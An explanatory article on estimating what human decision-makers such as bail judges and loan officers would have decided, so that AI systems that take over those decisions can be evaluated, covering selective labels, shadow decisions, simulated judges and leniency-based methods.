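# Building counterfactual human baselines to judge delegated AI decisions

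## What a human baseline is and why the records do not contain it

A human baseline is an estimate of the decisions people would have made on a set of cases, and of the outcomes that would have followed. Organisations need one when they hand decisions to an AI system and want to know whether the change helped. For example, a loan officer approves or refuses an application, a doctor decides whether to order a test, or a judge releases or detains a defendant, and later events show whether the choice was good. When an AI system makes these choices instead, its results alone are not enough to judge the change. If 6% of a lender's automated loans default, the lender cannot tell from that figure whether its loan officers would have done better.

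A delegated decision is one that an AI system makes and that takes effect without a person choosing the outcome. For example, a bank delegates a decision when its software refuses a loan application without involving a loan officer. A judge who reads a risk score and then rules has not delegated the ruling.

An AI override occurs when the AI's decision takes effect and differs from the one a person made or would have made. An override is explicit when the AI's decision replaces one a person already made, as when the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system reverses a tennis umpire's call on review. It is implicit when no person looked at the case, which is true of every override once people stop deciding altogether. For example, the bank's software refuses an applicant whom a loan officer would have approved, and nobody at the bank knows that this happened.

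### The missing decision and the missing outcome

Statisticians treat such questions with potential outcomes. Each case has one outcome for every decision someone could make, including the decisions nobody makes. A defendant has one outcome if released (appearing in court or not) and one if detained, but only one of them happens. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares judges and algorithms using the outcome under release. It scores decision-makers by how well their decisions separate defendants who would misbehave if released from those who would not.

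A human baseline consists of the decision the person would have made and the outcome that decision would have produced. Either can be missing from the records. In tennis, neither is missing, because the umpire's overruled call is on file and the call does not affect where the ball landed. If a machine reversed a judge's detention order, the order and the defendant's conduct after release would both be on file. If it reversed a release order, the order would still be on file, but nobody would learn how the defendant would have behaved at liberty. With an implicit override, the person's decision is missing too.

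A recorded human decision can also be unsuitable as a baseline. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) studied tennis umpires before and after the introduction of Hawk-Eye review. The adjusted share of balls that umpires called "in" was 42.8% without review and 49.0% with it, so umpires changed their own calls once a machine could correct them. A log of overruled calls therefore does not show what umpires would have done without Hawk-Eye.

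Human decisions are harder to reconstruct than AI decisions. As D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, an analyst can backtest an AI system by running it on old cases to see what it would have decided, because its inputs are fully known. Nobody can do this with a loan officer, who may also have relied on impressions that never entered the file. Different decision-makers may also treat the same person differently, as Chen, Li and Mao (2025) observe in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, so a baseline has to specify whose decision it estimates, such as that of the judge on duty or of an average judge in the same court.

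The baseline needs a human decision, which a forecast alone does not determine. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have underestimated the risk or accepted it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, discuss this as the "omitted payoff" problem: judges often weigh things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as retribution and deterrence in sentencing.

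### Why only the disagreements count

Suppose the AI and the person would both release a defendant. The defendant then has the same outcome under either system, and the case adds nothing to the difference between them. The same holds when both would detain. Write A for the AI's decision, H for the human one, and Y(A) and Y(H) for the outcomes that follow. Then

average of Y(A) − Y(H) over all cases = (share of cases where A ≠ H) × (average of Y(A) − Y(H) over those cases).

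The disagreement set consists of the cases where A ≠ H. If an AI system differs from people on 2% of cases, its overrides can change the overall result only a little, however good or bad they are.

The formula assumes that the outcome of a case depends only on the decision, not on who made it, and that a decision on one case does not affect the outcome of another. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that the first assumption could fail in court if a judge told the defendant about the algorithm's recommendation and the defendant behaved differently as a result. The second would fail if the jail were full, because detaining one person could then force the release of someone else. If either assumption fails, a case can turn out differently after delegation even when the AI and the person agree on the decision.

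### A thousand bail cases

Bail is the setting researchers have studied most closely. Police in the United States arrest over 10 million people a year, and soon after each arrest a judge decides whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) explain in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that the law ties this decision to a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, the decisions fall as follows.

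| | AI would release | AI would detain |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge would release** | 640 | 60 |
| **Judge would detain** | 90 | 210 |

Judges release 700 people and the AI would release 730. They disagree on 150 cases, or 15%.

Suppose that judges make the decisions, and that 15 of the 60 people whom only they would release miss their court date. Suppose also, for the moment, that 9 of the 90 people whom only the AI would release would have missed theirs. Switching to the AI then removes 15 missed dates and adds 9, a change of −6 over 150 disagreements, or −0.04 per disagreement. Because the judges and the AI disagree in 15% of cases, the average change per case is 0.15 × −0.04 = −0.006, or six fewer missed dates per thousand cases. The AI also detains 30 fewer people.

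The figure of 9 is uncertain because, when judges decide, the 90 people are in jail and nobody knows how many would have missed their dates if released. The true number could be anything from 0 to 90, so the change in missed dates could range from 15 fewer to 75 more.

The verdict also depends on what counts as a mistake. If 20 of the 90 people only the judges detain would have missed court, using the AI results in five more missed dates than using the judges. But it also results in fewer unnecessary detentions, since 45 of the people only the AI detains would have appeared, compared with 70 of those only the judges detain. If a missed date and an unnecessary detention count equally, the AI makes 65 errors in the cases where they disagree and the judges make 85. The AI matches the judges on missed dates if 15 of the 90 would have missed court, and on total errors if 30 would have.

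The outcomes of the 210 people whom both the AI and the judges would detain are also unknown, but they don't affect the comparison. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an evaluator gains by using this fact. Calculating the best and worst cases separately for the AI and the judges, then subtracting, counts the uncertainty about the 210 twice. In the example, the difference in total errors would range from 270 fewer to 330 more. Subtracting case by case first cancels the 210 and narrows the range to between 60 fewer and 120 more. That range is still too wide to tell which system is better, but all the remaining uncertainty is about 90 identifiable people.

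### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Earlier human decisions determine which outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels, appear in the data. A judge has to release a defendant before the court can learn whether the defendant returns. A lender learns about repayment only if it lends, and an employer learns about job performance only if it hires.

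Past records can show whether an AI was right to be stricter than the human decision-maker, but not whether it was right to be more lenient. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Where the AI would have refused a loan that the officers had made, the repayment record showed whether the AI was right. Where the AI would have lent and the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. Bail data have the same gap. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City arrests and found that judges released 48.5% of the defendants in its riskiest 1%. The researchers could check the algorithm's predictions for those released, 56.3% of whom failed to appear in court. They could not do the same for defendants the algorithm rated as safe and judges jailed.

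Whether judges or the AI decide the thousand cases, the records lack outcomes for part of the disagreement set. Judges release the 60 and jail the 90, so the records show how the released defendants behaved but not what the 90 would have done if released. If the AI decides instead, it releases the 90 and jails the 60, and the missing outcomes are those of the 60.

Estimating the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released can be wrong, because the judge may have had a reason for jailing the others that is not in the data. If released defendants with the same age, charge and record miss court 10% of the time, the estimate would be that 9 of the 90 jailed defendants would have done so. But the judge may have heard a remark in the courtroom or known that a family member was willing to vouch for a defendant. Such private information would make the jailed group different from the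 released group even when the two look identical on paper. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as compounding the problem of missing outcomes, because the person who caused them to be missing may have seen more than the algorithm did.

More data of the same kind does not help. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of the outcome among people with features X whom a human selected. The evaluator wants P(Y | X), the chance among everyone with those features. Likewise, Chen and colleagues point out that even with unlimited cases, the error rate on labelled cases can settle at a value different from the error rate for the whole population. Some kinds of case may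 have no labels at all. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no comparable released defendants to learn from.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. For example, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, which uses the fact that lenient judges release people whom strict judges would jail.

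### Three systems and three kinds of record

The phrase "AI versus humans" can refer to several different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish three decision-making systems: human alone, human with AI, and AI alone. A person who decides after seeing an AI recommendation belongs to the human-with-AI system, even though the person makes the final choice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that findings about one comparison do not settle another. A tool may predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions when it advises them, for instance because they ignore the advice.

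Which system generated the records determines what an evaluator can recover from them.

| Records from | Human-alone decision | Outcomes in the disagreement set |
|---|---|---|
| Before delegation | On file | Known for the 60, missing for the 90 |
| Assisted use | Missing wherever the person saw advice | Depends on which advice the person followed |
| After delegation | Missing | Known for the 90, missing for the 60, but nobody can tell which cases these are |

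Records from before delegation are the most useful of the three for this purpose. An analyst can run the AI on the old files and fill in all four cells of the bail table. Within the disagreement set, only the outcomes of the 90 remain unknown.

After delegation, the court can no longer fill in the table. It has only a list of 730 people released and 270 detained. The 90 are among the 730 and the 60 are among the 270, but the files do not identify them. Knowing that judges used to release 70% of similar defendants helps little, because that rate is compatible with as few as 30 disagreements, if judges would have released only people the AI also released, and as many as 570, if the two groups released overlapped as little as possible.

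Records of assisted use contain both the AI's recommendation and a human decision, but the advice has already affected that decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a change in Kentucky in June 2011, when judges who already had access to risk predictions began to receive explicit recommendations as well. For cases near the cut-off, a recommendation against money bail raised the rate of decisions without money bail by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that when a judge follows such a recommendation and the released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge and the algorithm differed on 284 of 943 cases when the judge had not seen its recommendation, and on 232 of 948 when the judge had.

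Advice removes only some of the disagreement, though. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) pooled ten datasets in which people and an AI initially disagreed on about a third of cases. People took the advice only 34% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right. An evaluator who treats assisted decisions as the human baseline will therefore tend to underestimate how often the AI and an unaided person differ. If advice led judges to release 30 of the 90, the number of apparent disagreements would fall from 150 to 120.

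### Evidence from people overriding algorithms

Most field evidence on disagreement between people and algorithms concerns human overrides, in which a person departs from an algorithm's recommendation. In the courts this is close to inevitable because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe, a human adjudicator makes the final decision with or without a tool. The most detailed study of overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the remaining 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the mean.

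For one particular change, it is reasonable to infer from this result that letting an AI override these judges would do good. The change is to keep the same algorithm and court but remove the judges' power to depart from the recommendation, which replaces a human using AI with AI alone. Angelova and colleagues draw this conclusion, writing that automating release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct.

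The inference is much weaker for a court that has never used an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues measured overrides, the disagreements that remained after judges had seen the algorithm's advice. An AI that replaced unaided judges would also overrule them in cases where advice would have changed their minds, and there is no reason to expect the same average effect in both groups of cases. Judges may reject advice because they know something the algorithm does not, or because they are stubborn, and the study found signs of both useful private information and noise.

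The comparison also holds each judge's release rate fixed, to separate skill at predicting misconduct from leniency. A newly delegated system usually has its own threshold, as in the bail example, where it releases 730 people instead of 700. Part of its effect would come from that change in the release rate, which a comparison at equal release rates leaves out.

Comparisons between judges and algorithms also depend on which algorithm is used. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools in use rest on older statistical methods, often with a handful of inputs. The tool in the Dane County trial uses nine factors, mostly about criminal history, and age is the only demographic one. Whether judges beat such a tool is weak evidence about how they would compare with a current AI system that reads the whole case file, because that system would disagree with them about different people.

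## Estimating what a person would have decided

People disagree with one another as well as with algorithms, so the disagreement set depends on whose decisions the baseline estimates. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, 2026) fitted a separate model to each of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who decide at bail hearings whether a defendant may leave without paying. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases. An AI that treated these defendants as one of the two magistrates does would rarely override that magistrate, but would override the other in almost all of these cases.

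### Which human, under which conditions

To find out what delegation changed, an evaluator needs to compare the AI with the person who would otherwise have decided the case. If a court assigns cases at random, nobody can say who that would have been, but the evaluator can use the average result across the judges on duty. Using a panel that votes on each case, or the best person available, would give a different result. For example, suppose each person decides 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly, different people's mistakes are independent, and the AI decides 85% correctly. The AI is then more accurate than the average person but less accurate than a three-person majority vote, which would be correct about 90% of the time.

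| Human comparison | Correct decisions | AI at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | Better |
| Majority of three people | 89.6% | Worse |
| Better of two people's attempts on each case | 96% | Worse |

The panel's figure is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, the chance that at least two of three people are right. The last figure is 1 − 0.2², the chance that at least one of two people is right. If people tend to make the same mistakes, both figures fall towards 80%. A hospital that never used panels would learn little from the second row about its own switch to AI, though it might learn that panels are worth trying.

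*TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgement in experimental research, uses a baseline of the third kind. At least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the baseline. This is a reasonable bar for testing whether AI exceeds expert performance. But the bar tends to rise as more experts attempt the task, so it may be higher than what a laboratory would get from hiring one researcher.

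Using only the best tenth of decision-makers as the baseline can also reverse the conclusion about whether the AI decides better than people. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the same algorithm outperformed most of the judges who overrode it but did worse than a few. The comparison with those few matters if the court could give them all the cases or teach the other judges to decide as they do. Some judges will rank in the top tenth on past results because they were lucky, so an evaluator should measure the selected judges again on new cases.

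The baseline should also give people the time, information and tools they would really have had. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' ratings for one patient varied much more when the visit was short (a median standard deviation of 1.39, against 0.77 for a longer visit). A clinic with short visits would overestimate its doctors' consistency if it tested them in long ones. *TasteVal* paid its experts to read about the field for 4–16 hours before they started, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. A laboratory whose researchers already use AI for those steps would need a different baseline, because it would be replacing people who have AI assistance. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models, developers should report the number of people in a human baseline, their expertise,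 their tools and their time limit.

The person's goal matters as well. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The call workers are looking for children at risk, but the risk models in use predict whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. When a call worker sends a social worker to a family that needs help but not removal, the model's measure counts this as a mistake, even though it is a good decision by the agency's standards.

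The same difficulty affects a result from the law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 which state's law applied in a hypothetical car-accident case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Klerman and Spamann. GPT-5 chose correctly every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. If the goal is to apply the law as written, GPT-5 did much better. But in half of the versions of the case the law was a flexible standard, and Posner and Saran note that some of the judges' apparent errors there may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

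### Decisions on file and shadow decisions

The easiest human decisions to obtain are those people made before the AI replaced them, because the organisation already has the records. These decisions also had real consequences. They are a poor guide to what people would decide on their own if those people saw an algorithm's advice, since Albright found that recommendations changed judges' rulings. The cases and staff may also have changed by the time the AI takes over.

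The record of a real decision can be wrong. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for 100 rulings that none of their models could reproduce. In one, the database showed release without payment, but the magistrate's written comments argued against it. Someone had ticked more than one box on the form. It can also be unclear who made the decision. Auerbach and Sobel (2026) found in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* that different judges presided over the first and last hearings in 28.7% of the US asylum cases they examined. They attributed each outcome to the judge first assigned, because that judge's early choices may have shaped everything afterwards.

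When the files are out of date, an organisation can collect shadow decisions, in which a person decides a live case without seeing the AI's decision or affecting the outcome. Breast screening shows that independent duplicate decisions are practical on a large scale. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), two radiographers and then two radiologists read each of 106,093 mammograms, and the radiologists did not at first know what the radiographers had recommended.

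The drawback is that every shadow decision takes as much work as a real one. Shadowing only a random sample of cases keeps the work manageable. If the AI and people disagree on 15% of cases, 1,000 shadow decisions will usually be enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points, and will turn up about 150 disagreements to study. The organisation cannot shadow only the disagreements, because after delegation nobody knows which cases those are.

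Shadow decisions can differ from real ones for two reasons. Someone who reads only the file misses what a judge would have noticed in the courtroom. People may also take less care, or be cautious in different ways, when nothing depends on their answer. Auerbach and Sobel similarly worry that officials tested on model cases may know the expected answer and behave differently at work.

### Models trained on past decisions

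An analyst can also use past decisions to predict new ones. The model estimates

h(x) = P(human says yes | x),

where x stands for the recorded features of a case. Selective labels are not a problem at this stage. The outcome of a refused loan is missing, but the refusal itself is on file, so the model can learn from every past case. It can then supply a prediction for any number of new cases at almost no cost.

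The main difficulty is getting enough data, especially to model one particular person. Manchanda and colleagues had 22,361 usable cases and still had to leave out three of 24 magistrates who had decided too few. For 17 of the remaining 21, a decision tree at most five questions deep reproduced at least 85% of rulings. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it excludes the rulings that none of the good models could reproduce, about 18% of the total. The magistrates also refused release without payment in 82.5% of all usable cases, so a rule that always refused would have matched them that often.

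The models also failed to transfer from one magistrate to another. Models fitted to one magistrate's rulings were wrong on about 6% of that magistrate's own cases and on many more of two colleagues' cases. A model fitted to everyone's rulings can estimate the average across the court, but it may not describe any individual magistrate.

The choice of person matters less on cases where everyone would decide alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues devised a way to find such cases even when only one expert has seen each. They train a model of the experts' decisions, look for cases where its predictions are nearly certain, and calculate how much each expert's past decisions influence those predictions. If a prediction rests on many experts, they infer that experts agree about cases of this kind. If it rests on one or two, the certainty may only reflect those people's habits. The method allows for experts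 seeing different kinds of cases, as call workers on night shifts do. It cannot show that the experts are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that consistent decisions may come from a shared bias.

An uncertain prediction can have several explanations. Suppose h(x) = 0.7 for some group of defendants. Each judge may be inconsistent, releasing such people seven times in ten. Or seven judges in ten may always release them and the rest never do. Or every judge may release only those with a relative in the courtroom, who make up 70% of the group. We cannot distinguish these explanations from the recorded features alone, and how good the human decisions were depends partly on which one is true.

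### The predicted judge

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether unrecorded factors in judges' decisions improved those decisions. They trained a model on New York City cases to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, using no data on who later missed court. Judges saw the defendant as well as the file, so if their departures from the model's predictions reflected private information, they should have done better than the model.

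The researchers began with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, because the court knew how those people had behaved. They then simulated jailing more of them, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to jail, and compared the result with what stricter judges had achieved on similar cases. The next most lenient fifth of judges had jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number in the model's order would have reduced them by 13.4%. Jailing an extra 4.7% in that order would have matched the judges' reduction.

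So a model that only imitated judges did better than the judges. Dawes (1971) had called this effect "judgmental bootstrapping". It probably happens because the model keeps what judges do regularly and drops what varies from one case to the next. If a judge is stricter than usual on a bad day, the model averages that out. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that mood and a defendant's appearance could cause such noise. They also found that models trained on one judge's cases at a time still beat the actual judges, so pooling many judges' opinions cannot be the whole explanation.

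A judge's reason for a ruling can be real and still be a poor guide to whether the defendant will return to court. Manchanda and colleagues read the 100 unexplained rulings from Harris County and traced every one to a form error, charges in another county or a detail missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been. But they had no outcomes with which to test those reasons. Their finding is therefore compatible with the New York test, which used outcomes and found that the unrecorded influences made decisions worse on average. That average covers only one city, and some judges' private information may still have been valuable.

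The simplest way to turn h(x) into a decision is to take the more likely one, "yes" whenever h(x) exceeds one half. This removes people's inconsistency and so makes them look better than they are. *Transcendence* (2024) proves a version of this for a simple case, an expert who knows the right answer but with some probability ρ picks at random. With two options and ρ = 0.3, the expert is right 0.7 + 0.15 = 85% of the time. A model that learns the expert's behaviour perfectly and always gives the likelier answer is right 100% of the time, so an evaluator using it would conclude that people never make mistakes. If the model has learned from many people, choosing the likeliest answer also works like a vote among them, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that this removes uncorrelated errors.

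The shortcut of assigning each case its more likely decision also miscounts disagreements. If judges would release 70 of 100 defendants with identical records, all 100 are releases in the baseline. If the AI also releases all 100, there appear to be no disagreements, even though judges would have jailed 30.

The remedy is to draw each decision at random using the predicted probability, so each of the 100 cases has a 70% chance of release. To count disagreements, an evaluator can skip the draw and use the probabilities directly. Each case the AI approves adds 1 − h(x) to the count, and each case it refuses adds h(x). In the example, this gives 100 × 0.3 = 30 disagreements.

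Drawing decisions at random gives the right number of releases and detentions, but it can misrepresent how good the human decisions were because it treats everything missing from the data as noise. Suppose 20 of the 100 defendants would miss court. Thirty detentions chosen at random would include about six of them, while judges with useful private information might have detained 15. Random draws therefore underrate people whose private information was good, whereas using the more likely decision overrates people who were merely inconsistent.

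### Language models as simulated decision-makers

A language model can produce a decision on any case that fits into a prompt, even where there are no past decisions to learn from, and using one costs far less than asking a person. But tests from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to trust the result in individual cases.

In Posner and Saran (2026), *Judge AI*, GPT-4o decided a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an experiment. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, even when it was prompted to imitate professional judges. Their later test, *Silicon Formalism*, suggests that this mismatch grows as AI improves. The judges followed the law 52% of the time, and only older models without step-by-step reasoning did as poorly. A model that applies the law perfectly is therefore a bad estimate of what these judges would have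 decided, though it may be a better judge.

Language models also vary too little. In one scenario from the preventive-care study, the median standard deviation of ratings was 0.40 for the models and 0.77 for physicians. A baseline built from language models would leave out much of the human inconsistency that an AI system might remove.

Both legal tests used invented cases. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated people with real customers who were deciding whether to spend their own money. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model everything said so far and asked for the customer's next message. A second model then rated how close the customer seemed to buying, from 0 to 4, in both the real and simulated messages.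 Simulated messages scored only 0.09 points higher than real ones for customers who went on to buy, but 0.40 points higher for those who did not. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages and simulated ones in 13.5%.

Chen tried telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. Its responses became less keen overall, but the gap between its errors on buyers and non-buyers barely changed, because it now made some of the buyers too reluctant. The overall level of reluctance was roughly right, but the simulator was wrong about which people were reluctant, which is a serious fault in a baseline.

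Simulations of politicians' votes look better. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that Kreutner and colleagues (2025) simulated votes in the European Parliament with a weighted F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.793 out of 1. But politicians' positions are unusually public compared with the habits of loan officers or magistrates, which are mostly private.

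Giving the model detailed information about a person only slightly improves its predictions of that person's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and the twins in 19 preregistered studies. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic facts and 0.734 for one given no information about the person. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20.

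Simulated answers can be right on average and still be wrong about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among people would leave the average unchanged but destroy all information about individuals. In their tests, digital twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average. A human baseline needs that individual information because the disagreement set consists of individual cases.

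A simulator can still add something to a small sample of real decisions. Wang and colleagues use a method called prediction-powered inference. To estimate how often people would say yes, an analyst would calculate

average simulated answer over all cases + average of (human answer − simulated answer) over the sampled cases.

The second term corrects the simulator's average error, so the estimate stays sound even if the simulator is poor. With a very large number of simulated cases and optimal weighting, the simulator reduces the number of human shadow decisions needed by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between simulated and human answers. At r = 0.20 the reduction is 4%, so an organisation that needed 1,000 shadow decisions would still need about 960.

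### Checking a model of human decisions

An evaluator can check h(x) against human decisions that were not used to fit the model. The first check is calibration, which means that people said yes in about 70% of the cases where h(x) is about 0.7. Calibration is necessary because random draws rely on these probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model can distinguish between cases. If judges release 70% of defendants, a model that predicts 0.7 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. The evaluator therefore also needs to check that predictions differ between cases, and that they are accurate both for the cases the AI would approve and for those it would refuse.

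The test cases should come from a later period than the training cases, because the baseline must describe decisions after the handover. Rules can change in the meantime. Manchanda and colleagues used only cases from 2020 onwards because a 2019 legal settlement had overhauled the county's bail system. After full delegation, there are no new human decisions to test against unless the organisation keeps collecting them.

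Agreement with individual decisions is harder to interpret, because people do not always decide similar cases the same way. In Harris County, a magistrate ruled the same way on two similar cases about 76% of the time, and two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time, so no model can be expected to predict every ruling there.

A model can nevertheless match a person more often than the person does. Suppose a magistrate makes the more common ruling on some kind of case with probability p. Two of the magistrate's own rulings match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 76% when p is about 0.86. A model that always gives the more common ruling matches 86% of the time. A model that draws at random from the correct probabilities matches only 76% of the time, yet it is the more faithful imitation. Choosing between baselines by their match rate would therefore favour the one that flatters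 people. (The 76% probably understates the magistrates' consistency, since similar cases are not identical.)

An evaluator also cannot infer how often people agree from how often each says yes. Auerbach and Sobel make this objection to earlier studies of US asylum courts, which treated large gaps between judges' grant rates as proof that the result depended on which judge an applicant drew. In Los Angeles, for example, rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 9% to 81%. Two judges who each grant half their cases may agree on all cases, none, or any share in between. If their grant rates are p and q, the share of cases on which they agree can lie anywhere from |p + q − 1| to 1 − |p − q|.

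Auerbach and Sobel narrow this range by assuming that judges decide independently but read unrecorded evidence in the same direction. For example, testimony that makes one judge more likely to grant asylum does not make another less likely to. If two judges grant shares p and q of cases with the same recorded features, they must then agree on at least pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of them, the level expected by chance. For two judges who each grant half of such cases, the minimum rises from 0 to 50%. Their reanalysis found limited differences between judges and substantial potential agreement. Where the assumption is doubtful, it is safer to measure agreement by having different judges decide the same cases.

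The most direct evidence that agreement is a weak measure comes from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when AI agents should act on their own and when they should ask the user first. Three computer-science students labelled 156 short scenarios, such as whether an agent told to tidy a folder should permanently delete a file. Pochampally then wrote a crude rule that looks for 15 phrases suggesting missing information and 14 words suggesting risk. The rule matched the students' majority label on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten AI models tested. Each student agreed with the other two on 74–80% of scenarios.

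The benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one important respect, such as whether the user can undo the action. The keyword rule changed its answer in only nine pairs, while the models responded as intended in 22 to 34. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that a bad policy could score well, so its score is not evidence of how such rules would do on new cases. It does show that a baseline could match most human decisions while ignoring the facts people based them on.

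An evaluator can test any model of human decisions with paired cases that differ in one fact, such as a pending charge, and see whether the predicted decision changes as much as real people's decisions do. In one comparison, the share of students' votes in favour of going ahead fell from 80.6% to 52.8% when the user had not asked for the action, while every AI model's rate of going ahead fell by at least 78 percentage points. A baseline built from those models would have predicted the right direction of change but greatly exaggerated its size.

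## Using lenient and strict decision-makers to recover missing outcomes

When a strict judge jails a defendant, a more lenient judge in the same court may have released someone very similar, and the court has a record of what that person did next. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, an evaluator can use the lenient judge's cases to estimate how defendants jailed by the strict judge would have behaved if released. Evaluators can therefore use this leniency design to learn something about the people whom an AI would release but most judges would jail.

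### Why chance assignment helps

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases, and the staff rota alone determines which judge hears each case. Apart from chance differences, the two groups of defendants are alike, including in things nobody recorded, such as whether a relative came to court. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 126 (14%) miss their court date. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 (12%) miss theirs.

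Because the defendants are alike, the difference in results must come from the judges' decisions. The lenient judge's 200 extra releases lead to 42 extra missed court dates, or 21 per 100 releases. An analyst who had only the strict judge's files might have guessed 12 per 100, the rate among the people that judge released. That guess would be too low because the people the strict judge jailed were riskier than those released, perhaps for reasons missing from the data.

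Chen and colleagues describe the judge's identity as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. This requires three things:

- The judges must differ in how often they release similar people.
- The assignment of cases must be unrelated to defendants' unrecorded traits and to how they would behave if released.
- The judge must affect the recorded outcome only by releasing or jailing the defendant.

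A bank might meet the second condition if it assigns each application to whichever loan officer is free. It would not meet the condition if it sends difficult applications to senior officers, because they would then be refusing applicants from a riskier pool.

The method also needs several decision-makers. Once a court has delegated every case to one AI system with one threshold, there is no more lenient decision-maker whose cases could supply the missing outcomes. An evaluator who wants to use this method should therefore collect the records, including who decided each case, before the court delegates its decisions.

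### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposed contraction as a way to test an algorithm without guessing any outcomes. With the two judges above, it works as follows:

1. Take the lenient judge's 1,000 cases and set aside the 100 people that judge jailed. The court knows the outcomes of the other 900.
2. Have the AI rank the 900 by risk, without using their outcomes.
3. Remove the 200 it ranks riskiest. The remaining 700 are 70% of the original 1,000, which matches the strict judge's release rate.
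4. Count the missed dates among the 700 and compare them with the missed dates among the 700 people the strict judge released.

Suppose 56 of the 200 people removed in step 3 had missed court. The AI's list then contains 126 − 56 = 70 missed dates, compared with 84 for the strict judge. At the same release rate, the AI's choices produce 14 fewer missed dates per thousand cases.

Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, because the gap's standard error is about 12 with only 1,000 cases on each side. Analysts can reduce the noise by pooling judges into groups of similar leniency. They can also apply the method outside the courts. Chen and colleagues cite work on immigration detention by Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi (2022) that relied on near-random placement in prisons with different release rates.

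The result in step 4 combines the AI's choices with those of the lenient judge, who had already jailed 100 people. If the judge was good at spotting the most dangerous defendants, the AI gets credit for the judge's skill.

An evaluator can find out how much this matters, because the AI can score the 100 jailed people too. Suppose it ranks 20 of them among the 700 safest of the full 1,000. Acting alone, it would release those 20 and jail the 20 riskiest people on its list of 700. If 3 of the people it would now jail had missed court, its total would be 67 plus the number of the 20 newly released people who would have missed court. The strict judge's total was 84, so the AI would do worse only if at least 18 of those 20 would have missed court.

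Contraction also works only up to the release rate of the most lenient person. With these two judges, an evaluator can test an AI that releases 70% or 85% of defendants but not one that releases 95%, since neither judge released that many.

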